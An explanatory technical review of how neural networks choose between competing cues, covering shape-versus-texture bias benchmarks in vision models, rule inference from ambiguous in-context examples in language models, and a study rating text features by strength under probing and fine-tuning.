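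A final problem is that shape bias measures only the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at texture without getting much better at shape. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained ResNet-50 with a filter that emphasises edges, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%. Shape answers increased only from 11.7% to 12.8%, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9%.

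### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, replaced conflict images with ordinary photographs, suppressed one kind of information in them and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 classes, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

Cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces suppressed global shape. A 6-by-6 grid suppressed local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel. A filter suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges, and converting the image to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people classified the same images after seeing each for a fifth of a second. They chose from written class names rather than the icons used in the original experiment, which showed the objects' outlines and might have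 encouraged people to answer by shape.

The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained after each change.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
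| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. Suppressing local shape hurt performance more than suppressing texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffles, so its reliance on local shape was not a fixed property of the architecture either.

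But the 6-by-6 shuffle was a stronger manipulation than the smoothing filter. By the researchers' measures, the shuffle left only 18% of the shape, while the filter left about 52% of the texture. A network that depended equally on shape and texture would therefore probably do worse on the shuffled images. This imbalance may not explain the whole difference, because a stronger blur, which left about 35% of the texture, gave broadly similar results in their wider experiments.

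Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. To test the effect of these lines, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from an 8-by-8 shuffle over the original photographs. The basic ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54 with the lines alone and to 0.07 with the full shuffle. The lines may therefore account for much of the loss, but not all of it. The control doesn't completely separate the effect of added lines from the effect of broken contours, because the lines can also interrupt contours.

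A more basic problem is that suppression measures whether a network needs a cue, not which cue it follows when two disagree. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy without global shape and 97.9% without texture, so by this measure they hardly needed either, yet they overwhelmingly chose shape in the conflict experiment. Removing the preferred cue from a photograph may barely reduce accuracy when the remaining cues are sufficient.

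The method is more informative about the effect of training data. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Suppressing texture reduced performance most in the networks trained on aerial and satellite images, where classes such as farmland often differ in their surface patterns. Networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour. These results support the view that networks rely on the cues that are predictive in their training data, although a cue may also be easier to extract from one kind of image than from another.

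### Measuring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes. People recognise ten of these classes, such as hourglasses, mainly by shape and the other ten, such as strawberries, mainly by texture. Each shape image shows white contours on a black background. Each texture image consists of rearranged patches from inside the object, with no outline.

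The researchers score a network by where the correct class appears in its ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its sensitivity to a cue is the mean reciprocal rank,

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image *i*. A first place counts as 1, a second place as 0.5 and a hundredth place as 0.01. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. This is still a ratio, but the researchers report the sensitivities alongside it.

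The new images are much more legible. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet put the correct class first for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, on average. ResNet-50 showed no clear preference, with a sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture. As expected, a BagNet with 9-pixel patches barely responded to the contour drawings. Its sensitivity was 0.05 to shape and 0.72 to texture.

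The two benchmarks differ most on *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from images with tiny alterations designed to fool it. One strongly trained version of ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 74% on the conflict images, compared with 22% for the standard network, but its shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS was 0.43, lower than the standard network's 0.56. Kim and colleagues consider the 74% misleading because adversarial training does not aim to improve shape recognition.

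Both results could still be correct. Adversarial training might make a network worse at recognising contour drawings but still lead it to classify by shape when shape and texture conflict. No REFINED-BIAS image puts the two cues in conflict, so the benchmark measures how well a network recognises each cue in isolation. Its "preference" score is closer to relative extractability than to the feature preference that conflict tests aim to measure. It is also an imperfect measure of extractability, because the shape and texture images come from different classes. A network might recognise hourglasses more easily than strawberries for reasons unrelated to shape and texture.

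Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised models' shape preference scores. This is weaker support than it seems because it assumes those methods work as intended, which is one of the things a benchmark should be used to test.

### Vision-language models

CLIP, an image network trained to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment. It kept 75.8% of its accuracy when the researchers suppressed local shape, almost the same as people. On Tartaglini and colleagues' faded-background images, CLIP preferred texture when the background was fully visible and shape when it was white. In Kim and colleagues' tests, three OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP, all showed a significant shape preference on REFINED-BIAS, but the conflict images gave no consistent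 result.

Training with captions may encourage a network to use shape, but CLIP also trained on about 400 million image–caption pairs, far more data than a standard ImageNet network. In the OpenCLIP tests, the researchers froze each model and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet labels, which could itself have introduced a preference for shape or texture. These experiments test only the image-processing part of a vision-language model. In a chat model, a language model produces the answer from that part's output, and it might weigh the cues differently or respond to the wording of the question.

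### What remains of the texture-bias claim

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith; Tartaglini and colleagues; and Kim and colleagues all replicated the finding that a standard ResNet-50 mostly follows texture on Geirhos and colleagues' original images. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this bias to ImageNet and showed that different training data could reverse it. They did not claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature, and that claim has not held up.

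It is less certain what the networks were responding to. If a clock texture contains small clocks, a network could answer "clock" because of local shape, as Burgert and colleagues suggest. Their results are compatible with the original ones if standard networks rely more than people do on small details, whether of shape or texture. After a 6-by-6 shuffle, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%, so the difference between them is large even without conflict images.

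Defenders of conflict images can also partly answer the complaint about backgrounds by citing a control experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still preferred shape, and the networks' texture bias weakened but did not disappear. The researchers considered these results harder to interpret because shape and texture were less clearly distinct than in the stylized images.

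A conflict image is not necessarily flawed because one cue is easier to recognize than the other. If networks can recognize a texture that people can't, that is a real difference between them, and a difference in ease of extraction might be what causes a preference. The inequality is a flaw when style transfer creates it, for example by obscuring a keyboard's shape with elephant-skin texture. The result then provides little evidence about how the network treats keyboards in photographs.

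Comparisons between networks are also easier to interpret than a single score. If two architectures are trained on the same photographs in the same way, the cues' predictivity is the same for both, so a difference in shape bias must come from the networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared 16 high-performing networks in this way and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias. They suggest that such networks are better at extracting shape. Conflict images can support this claim about extractability, but one network's score alone cannot show whether that network extracts texture more easily than shape.

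## Which rule a language model infers from ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. The user writes a few inputs with their labels, then a new input, and the model continues the text with a label. The examples change the model's activations, and therefore its answer, but its weights stay the same.

Prompts usually contain few examples, so more than one rule often fits them. Which rule the model infers then depends heavily on what it learned during training.

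### What two GPT-3 models preferred

Si and colleagues built prompts from datasets for four tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence entails another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They paired each task's usual label with several competing features. Every prompt had 16 fully ambiguous examples in random order, eight with each label, and the labels were digits that gave no hint of the task. For each pair of features, they sampled three prompts and tested the model on 1,200 examples where the features disagreed.

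The experiments tested two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The base model, davinci, was trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions. The table gives the share of answers that matched the target feature for some of the pairs.

| Target feature | Competing feature | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
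|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | source (film site or general review site) | 56% | 92% |
| | length | 98% | 99% |
| | final punctuation mark | 98% | 99% |
| Entailment | genre of the text | 12% | 66% |
| | word overlap | 31% | 61% |
| | length | 48% | 73% |
| Answer to the question | word overlap | 41% | 71% |
| | passage length | 38% | 75% |
| Toxicity | race mentioned | 53% | 51% |
| | length | 37% | 46% |

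Both models followed sentiment over every competing feature, except that the base model had little preference between sentiment and the review's source. On entailment and question answering, the base model leaned towards the competing features and the instruction-tuned model towards the target. Si and colleagues say the base model prefers shallow lexical features, but its strongest preference was for genre, which depends on what the text is about. On toxicity, both models' answers matched the target 46% of the time on average.

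A score near 50% can also mean that a model can't use the target feature. The study has no single-feature control tasks like those in MSGS to rule this out, but in one condition half the examples contradicted the competing feature, so only the target feature predicted all the labels. Even then, the base model's answers matched toxicity only 51% of the time and entailment only 53%. The model may therefore have favored genre over entailment by default, because it could barely use entailment even when only entailment fit all the examples.

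### Planted cues and length

Smaller models were much more susceptible to surface cues, even when the target was sentiment. Tang, Kong and colleagues tested GPT-2 and OPT, a family of open models, in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023). Each prompt contained four labelled reviews, and they added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to every review with one of the labels. They then added it to test reviews with the other label. On a standard set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 90% to 68% for an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters and from 96% to 62% for one with 13 billion.

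Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their results are mixed. On product reviews, the largest OPT model lost 35 points because of the planted sentence, while the three smaller ones lost 49 to 59. When extracting a name or a date, the largest OPT model also lost less accuracy than the smallest.

Length is a more natural cue. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, filled prompts with the longest examples of one class and the shortest of the other. With 16 examples, five models of up to 8 billion parameters became less accurate on test inputs whose length didn't match their class's pattern in the prompt. The bias generally appeared at around eight examples and grew with more. It showed no consistent trend with model size across four sizes of OPT.

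In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding examples generally reduced the damage. This may be because a planted sentence stands out in the first example, while a difference in length becomes clear only after several.

### Steering a model towards one feature

Si and colleagues also tried four ways of telling GPT-3 which feature to use:

- They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long". For some features they also put a question like "End punctuation?" before the label, which comes close to an instruction.
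- They began the prompt with an instruction that described the feature.
- They followed each example with a one-sentence explanation of its label, so that the model would write one for the test input before answering.
- They replaced half of the examples with disambiguating ones, so the other feature was right only half the time.

The next table gives the average share of answers that matched the intended feature with the prompt unchanged, and the percentage-point change each method produced. The target averages exclude sentiment because both models already preferred it.

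| | Base model, towards target | Tuned model, towards target | Base model, towards competing | Tuned model, towards competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model but worked well on the model trained to follow them. Disambiguating examples helped on average in all four settings, though they were not always the most effective. For the tuned model, a description of the competing feature could have a larger effect than eight examples that contradicted the target.

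These averages combine very different cases. The next table shows how often the tuned model's answers matched the competing feature when Si and colleagues tried to steer the model toward that feature.

| Competing feature (target) | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the review (sentiment) | 8% | 99% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
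| Length (sentiment) | 1% | 72% | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Final punctuation mark (sentiment) | 1% | 3% | 15% | 50% | 2% |
| Word overlap (entailment) | 39% | 36% | 35% | 42% | 52% |

Eight disambiguating examples switched the instruction-tuned model almost completely from sentiment to the source of the review. When the alternative cue was punctuation, eight examples raised the model's use of it only from 1% to 2%. The base model's use of punctuation rose more, from 2% to 27%, so instruction tuning may have strengthened the preference for sentiment.

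The 50% for punctuation with explanations may only mean that the model gave every test review the same label. This is a real possibility because the base model scored 50.0% with label words and 50.1% with explanations on word overlap in question answering, almost exactly what a constant answer would produce.

### How a strong preference withstands the examples

One explanation treats the model as weighing rules by their odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe in-context learning as adding evidence to a prior belief. For two rules *A* and *B* and examples *D*, Bayes' rule gives

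$$\log\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i, A)}{p(y_i\mid x_i, B)}.$$

The first term on the right is the model's initial preference between the two rules, and the sum is the evidence from the *N* examples. If both rules predict an example's label equally well, that example adds log 1, which is zero. Sixteen fully ambiguous examples therefore don't change the odds between the rules.

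Suppose a model starts by favouring sentiment over punctuation by a million to one, and treats any label in a prompt as 75% likely to be right. Each disambiguating example then favours punctuation by three to one. Eight examples together favour it by 6,561 to one, which still leaves sentiment ahead by about 150 to one. Punctuation would become the more likely rule after 13 examples. A rule that starts only a hundred to one behind would need five examples.

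Real models may need even more examples. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, the evidence grows with $N^{1-\alpha}$ rather than with the number of examples, $N$, so each later example adds less. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

The prior odds have the same role here as the one-time penalty for learning a harder feature in Marty and colleagues' formula. But a rule can have low prior odds even if its feature is easy to extract, because people rarely write text that follows it.

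In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave models prompts in which positive reviews were labeled "NEG" and negative ones "POS". The usual rule and the flipped rule both depend on sentiment, so differences in how easily the model extracts features can't explain any resistance to flipping. An instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters classified 90% of film reviews correctly with no examples. With eight flipped examples, its answers matched the flipped labels 53% of the time and the true ones 47%.

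Krishna Kumar tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concludes that models of this size can't learn flipped labels from a few examples. The main evidence is that no answer was both correct and consistent with the flipped labels, which was guaranteed because no answer could be both. The accuracy scores are more informative. One flipped example lowered the Llama model's sentiment accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. That pattern would be expected if the examples were gradually overcoming a strong prior, in which case more examples might have completed the switch to the flipped labels, but the model could also have been guessing by then.

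### Ambiguity and conflict in newer models

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) use countries and cities to illustrate the difference between ambiguous and identifying examples. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" are ambiguous because they fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" are identifying because they fit only "name the largest city".

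In the experiment, two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, had to name the sport that researchers had assigned to a country. Some prompts used distinctive national sports, which pointed to one rule, and others used sports that several rules could explain.

| | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, ambiguous | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| 30 billion parameters, identifying | 18% | 41% | 56% |
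| 235 billion parameters, ambiguous | 27% | 27% | 20% |
| 235 billion parameters, identifying | 42% | 54% | 60% |

More examples helped a lot when they identified the rule and very little when they didn't, as the odds formula predicts. On a similar task that matched companies with people, examples that identified the rule again worked better, but their advantage did not grow with the number of examples. The larger model's accuracy fell from 94% with two such examples to 85% with eight. Each set of examples came from a pool of only ten pairs. Tong and colleagues scored answers only against the intended rule, so the results don't show which other rule the models followed when they were wrong.

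A controlled version of the test used small transformers trained to recognise addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17. All three operations turn the pair (0, 0) into 0, so that example is ambiguous. The networks' error was 6% when a prompt consisted of eight identifying examples, 11% when an average of eight out of 16 examples were identifying, and 13% when an average of eight out of 32 were. An ideal Bayesian learner's error would have been below 0.1% in all three cases. The error increased partly because the number of identifying examples varied between the mixed prompts, but a large share of ambiguous examples may also weaken the effect of the others.

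A single contrary example can have a large effect on a model that starts with no strong preference. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) replaced an arithmetic operator with a question mark, as in "8 ? 6 = 14", and asked models to work out the operator and apply it. In a second task, models had to learn the meanings of invented words. Without examples, four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models scored 32% to 42% on the first task and 3% to 8% on the second, so they had to rely on the examples in the prompt.

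With four to eight examples, one of which followed a different rule, accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven examples supported the correct rule. On the operator task, when the conflicting example turned one Qwen3 model's correct answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the minority rule 81% of the time. In GPT-3, eight examples had not been enough to make the model use punctuation instead of sentiment. On the operator task, one example was often enough to cause a wrong answer because models were not much more likely to infer one operator than the other to begin with.

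The odds formula doesn't fully explain this result, because seven examples against one should leave the majority rule well ahead. The loss of accuracy also depended on where in the prompt the conflicting example appeared, which would make no difference to an ideal learner. Jiao and colleagues trace part of the problem to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Disabling five to ten of these heads raised accuracy on the conflicting prompts by up to 11% (relative).

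They also trained linear probes to detect whether a prompt contained an example of each rule. With one conflicting example, the probes detected both rules from the early and middle layers on, while the models became confident in an answer only in the last layers. Both rules were therefore decodable regardless of which one the model used.

### Does extractability apply to prompts?

Si and colleagues consider Lovering and colleagues' notion of extractability difficult to extend to in-context learning. Measuring it requires training a classifier, and prompting a model involves no training.

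Some of the GPT-3 results look like an effect of relative extractability. The base model's answers matched length 2% of the time when the target was sentiment, 52% when it was entailment, 62% when it was the answer to a question and 63% when it was toxicity. They matched length more often on the targets that GPT-3 handled less well. The comparison is rough, because the definition of length varied slightly between tasks. Si and colleagues also suspect that models were difficult to steer towards word overlap because they have trouble recognising it.

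The punctuation result is harder to explain by extractability. The final mark is a single symbol in a predictable place, so it should be easy to extract, yet the tuned model did not use it even when it was the only feature that fit all the examples. Familiarity with the task is a likelier explanation. Sorting reviews by sentiment is a standard task, often with 1 for positive, while sorting them by final punctuation mark is very rare. Instruction tuning may also have included tasks like entailment and question answering, which would help explain why the tuned model tended to use the intended features on those tasks.

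*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between task recognition and task learning. In *task recognition*, a model identifies a known task from the examples and applies what it has already learned about that task. In *task learning*, it picks up a new connection between inputs and labels. In experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, recognition alone gave better than trivial performance but did not improve with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both.

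Description length could help distinguish extractability from familiarity, and it suits prompts because a language model needs no retraining to produce the predictions involved. The prequential code requires a prediction for each label in turn, which the model makes as it reads a list of examples. A researcher could write prompts in which only one feature predicts the labels, then add up the bits needed to encode each label. The total would be the feature's description length in context.

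That total would still not separate the two explanations, because a model needs few bits both for a feature that is easy to read and for a task it knows well. A second measurement could come from a probe trained on the frozen model's activations for single inputs, with no examples in the prompt. Mehri and Schütze used a similar probe to predict the results of fine-tuning. If the probe learned sentiment and punctuation equally fast, but the model needed far more bits to learn punctuation in context, the gap would reflect how familiar the model is with each task. One could then check, across many pairs of features, whether the probe or the in-context total better predicts which feature the model follows.

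Looking inside the model may be less decisive. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) located separate attention heads for task recognition and task learning, and tested their effects by disabling them. However, they define task recognition more narrowly, as working out which label words are possible. In Si and colleagues' prompts, that means only working out that the answer must be 0 or 1. The task-learning heads would choose between the two digits whether sentiment was familiar to the model or merely easy to extract.

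A simpler test would be to label positive reviews 0 and negative ones 1, and leave everything else in the ambiguous prompts the same. This would reverse the usual labeling convention without changing how easy sentiment is to extract. If the model's preference for sentiment over punctuation became much weaker, part of the original preference must have come from familiarity with that convention.

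## Ranking features by a single strength score

Most of these experiments compare a few features, usually two at a time. If features have a stable order, a score for each one could predict which of any two a model will follow. Scimeca and colleagues found such an order for four visual cues. Three quite different architectures shared it, so they suggested that it depends only on the cues. In 2026, researchers posted a much larger test on the online forum LessWrong. They found that one score per feature predicts the outcome of most contests between text features, but that the scores change with how the classifier is trained.

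### 663 pairs of features

The researchers defined 37 features of short passages, each with two values. Some affect the whole text, such as whether it is in Spanish or English, or whether it uses leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits ("l33t5p34k"). Others concern style or content, such as hedging, a medical subject, or false claims presented as fact. A few are marks that a program inserts once, such as the word "walnut" or a random string of characters.

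These features form 666 possible pairs, and the researchers could build all four combinations of values for 663 of them. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately.

In the contest between language and code, a classifier learns to label Spanish code X and English prose Y, and is then tested on Spanish prose and English code. The researchers also reversed the correlation, training on English code and Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. The training data was fully ambiguous in all of them.

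They built three kinds of classifier from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters:

- They fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y after reading a passage.
- They trained a linear probe on the original model's activations, averaged over every token (unit of text) in the passage.
- They trained another linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They call this the decision token.

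### Strength as a rating

The outcome of a contest between two features is a margin in log-odds, measured in *nats*. Suppose a classifier favours the answer that matches the language by 6 nats on Spanish prose and by 4 nats on English code. The margin of language over code is then the average, 5 nats, or odds of about 148 to 1.

The model gives each feature *A* a strength $s_A$ and predicts the margin between two features by subtraction:

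$$M_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, because the expected result of a game depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. Adding the same amount to every feature's strength therefore doesn't change the predictions.

Suppose language beats code by 5 nats and code beats hedging by 3. Language should then beat hedging by 8. If the measured margin is 11 instead, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results, so the researchers use least squares to find the strengths with the smallest total squared error. In this invented example, they are 10 for language, 4 for code and 0 for hedging.

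| Contest | Measured margin | Margin from the strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Language against code | 5 | 6 |
| Code against hedging | 3 | 4 |
| Language against hedging | 11 | 10 |

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) measures inconsistency by the sum of the margins around such a triangle. Here the sum is 5 + 3 − 11 = −3, and least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly over the three contests. If every pair has been compared and every triangle sums to zero, one score per item reproduces all the margins exactly. The larger the error left after the fit, the less reason there is to trust the ranking.

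Fitting strengths to known results is a weak test, so the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest, and predicted the missing margin. In the example, the predicted margin for language against hedging would be 8, which is off by 3.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to held-out margins (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
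| Transitivity | 98.4% | 99.7% |

The transitivity rate is how often *A* beats *C*, given that *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*. The order is very stable compared with random outcomes, which would give a rate of 50%.

High transitivity alone would not justify the rating model. Suppose *A* beats both *B* and *C* by 1 nat, and *B* beats *C* by 10. The order is transitive, but least squares gives *B* a higher strength than *A* and so predicts the wrong winner between them. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that the Elo score used in chess can fail in this way. The held-out margins are better evidence for the model because they test whether the differences add up. They mostly do, though predictions for fine-tuning are noticeably worse, and the relationship bends slightly at large differences, especially for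 the probe.

The researchers also checked whether unrelated properties of the passages could predict the winners. Topic and paragraph layout both scored 0.50, which is chance, and length scored 0.53. A predictor based on which words occur reached about 0.67. The researchers attribute this to features such as language and code, which naturally differ in vocabulary.

### Why large activation differences win with probes

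Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, and lying, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. For the probe on averaged activations, features were generally stronger if changing them from one value to the other moved the average activation further. This distance, calculated with the other feature balanced so that it cancelled out, explains most of the ranking.

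A short calculation shows why. Suppose a passage's average activation is a baseline *m* plus or minus a vector *a* for one feature and a vector *b* for the other. In ambiguous training data, one class is centred on *m* + *a* + *b* and the other on *m* − *a* − *b*. A simple probe reads along the line between them, in the direction *a* + *b*. A test passage on which the features disagree sits at *m* + *a* − *b*, and its score relative to the baseline is

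$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b) = \lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2.$$

The probe follows whichever feature has the longer vector, and the margin is the difference between the two features' strengths, as the rating model requires. Strength here is squared length, so vectors of length 3, 2 and 1 have strengths 9, 4 and 1. The first feature is stronger than the second by 5 and the second is stronger than the third by 3, and these margins add up to the 8 between the first and third. Real activations only approximate this, because features do not combine perfectly by addition.

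Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Training a linear probe normally favours small weights, either through an explicit penalty or through gradient descent. A feature that changes the activations a lot needs only a small weight to change the probe's output, so training favours that feature.

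*Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In a synthetic test, Holstege and colleagues made a competing feature five times larger and let it match the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples. An ordinary probe relied heavily on that feature. After whitening, the probe was almost perfectly accurate on test data where the feature was uninformative, as long as the data had fewer noise dimensions than examples. Because the competing feature contradicted the label in the other 10% of training examples, the result does not show that whitening would favour the target feature when the training data is fully ambiguous.

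Activation difference is only a proxy for extractability. A feature that moves the activations further is usually easier for a probe to detect, but a small, consistent movement can be just as easy if that direction has little noise. Description lengths for the 37 features would provide a more direct test.

### Fine-tuning follows a different order

Activation difference predicted fine-tuning less well. Across the 37 features, probe strength and fine-tuning strength had a rank correlation of 0.63, and the margins for individual pairs had a correlation of 0.52. The researchers call the relationship weak, though 0.63 may be better described as moderate. In an earlier set of 21 features, the rank correlation was 0.87. It fell mainly because of the inserted marks and safety-related features they added later, so the size of the gap depends partly on which features they chose.

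The inserted marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than their activation differences suggested. A random string that appears once in a long passage has little effect on an average over all the tokens. The researchers tentatively suggest that a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to the string wherever it appears, but they could not establish the cause.

The results by token position support this idea. Measurements at the decision token predicted the fine-tuning order much better than measurements averaged over the passage, even in other language models.

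| Measurement before fine-tuning | Averaged over the passage | At the decision token |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference in Qwen3-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Probe strength in three other models | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

Each figure is a rank correlation with the fine-tuning strengths of Qwen3-1.7B. Extractability thus predicts these strengths fairly well when measured at the decision token, where the model produces its answer. A measurement there reflects what the model has already gathered for its answer, whereas an average over the passage measures how much of a feature is present in the text.

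A feature's strength also depends on the layer. Language was strong in the first layers and strongest in the last, but fell sharply in the middle. The feature for whether a passage argued for a position was strongest in the middle layers and weaker at both ends. Lying and sycophancy ranked near the bottom in every layer.

These results look less favourable to probes than those of Mehri and Schütze, whose probe accuracy strongly predicted performance after fine-tuning. Differences in method could explain the contrast. They read activations at the last token of each name instead of averaging over a passage, and chose the most informative layer by cross-validation. They also whitened the activations, so a relation gained little just by moving them a lot. They had no competing feature, so they were predicting whether a model can generalise from one feature, not which of two it will adopt.

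### How far the order carries over

The probe order was almost the same in four other models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. These comparisons used 100 pairs, but the researchers' description is inconsistent about whether the pairs came from 37 features or the earlier 21.

Changing the format of the task had little effect. When the researchers presented the passages as a chat, the same feature won in 91 of 100 pairs. Training on preferences between answers also tended to favour the same features. Over 32 pairs, the results from in-context learning had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with those from fine-tuning, but the margins were about a sixth as large, and Qwen3-1.7B could barely classify passages from examples in a prompt.

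The order was less consistent when more than two features competed. When the researchers trained a classifier with six classes, each marked by its own feature, the agreement between probes and fine-tuning weakened, depending on the layer. A score that predicts which of two features a network adopts may therefore be less useful for ordinary data, where many cues can predict a label at once.

### When reversing the correlation changes the winner

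If a single score captures each feature's strength, it shouldn't matter which feature values appear together in training. For example, if mood is stronger than confidence, a model should follow mood whether the happy passages are confident or hedged.

For this pair, fine-tuning contradicted the prediction. When the researchers trained the model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood. When they trained it to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. No pair of fixed strengths can represent both results. If the margins were 3 nats for mood in the first case and 3 nats for confidence in the second, they would average to zero, which would suggest no preference even though the model had a clear one each time.

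Reversing the correlation also changed the winner when sycophancy competed with hedging or with asides in parentheses, and when argumentative structure competed with an inserted string. These changes usually involved features that were correlated in the model's activations, but some correlated pairs showed no large difference. The researchers found no rule that predicted which pairs would change.

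The model may be using a third property, such as enthusiasm, which might accompany both happiness and confidence. Enthusiasm would separate the classes well when happy passages are also confident, but poorly when they are hedged. A model that learned enthusiasm in the first case might then appear to follow mood on the test passages. The researchers did not test this explanation.

These reversals occurred almost only in fine-tuning, as expected from the calculation for probes. If the training classes are at *m* + *a* − *b* and *m* − *a* + *b*, the probe's direction is parallel to *a* − *b*. Its score for a test passage at *m* + *a* + *b* is again $\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2$, so the same feature determines the prediction.

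The ranking is also less reliable when two features are about equally strong. In such cases, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same label to nearly every passage. A margin near zero can therefore mean that the model uses neither feature, as can a linguistic bias score of 0. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

### Naming the intended feature

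A developer who knows which feature should decide the label can say so in the training prompt. Researchers tested this by describing one feature, such as the use of specific figures, and telling the model to ignore everything else. They compared the results with those from a neutral prompt of the same form.

Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned model towards it in the large majority of 1,326 tests, and usually helped when the named feature had been losing. Naming some of the strongest features, including leetspeak, moved the model away from them. The researchers suggest that these features had little room to gain.

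The averaged probe barely changed, even when the instruction came before the passage and the model could use it while processing the passage. The instruction changed the fine-tuned model's answer but hardly affected the passage's activations. The fine-tuning result may partly reflect the model's ability to follow instructions, as with the instructions given to GPT-3, rather than a change in what it learns from ambiguous labels.

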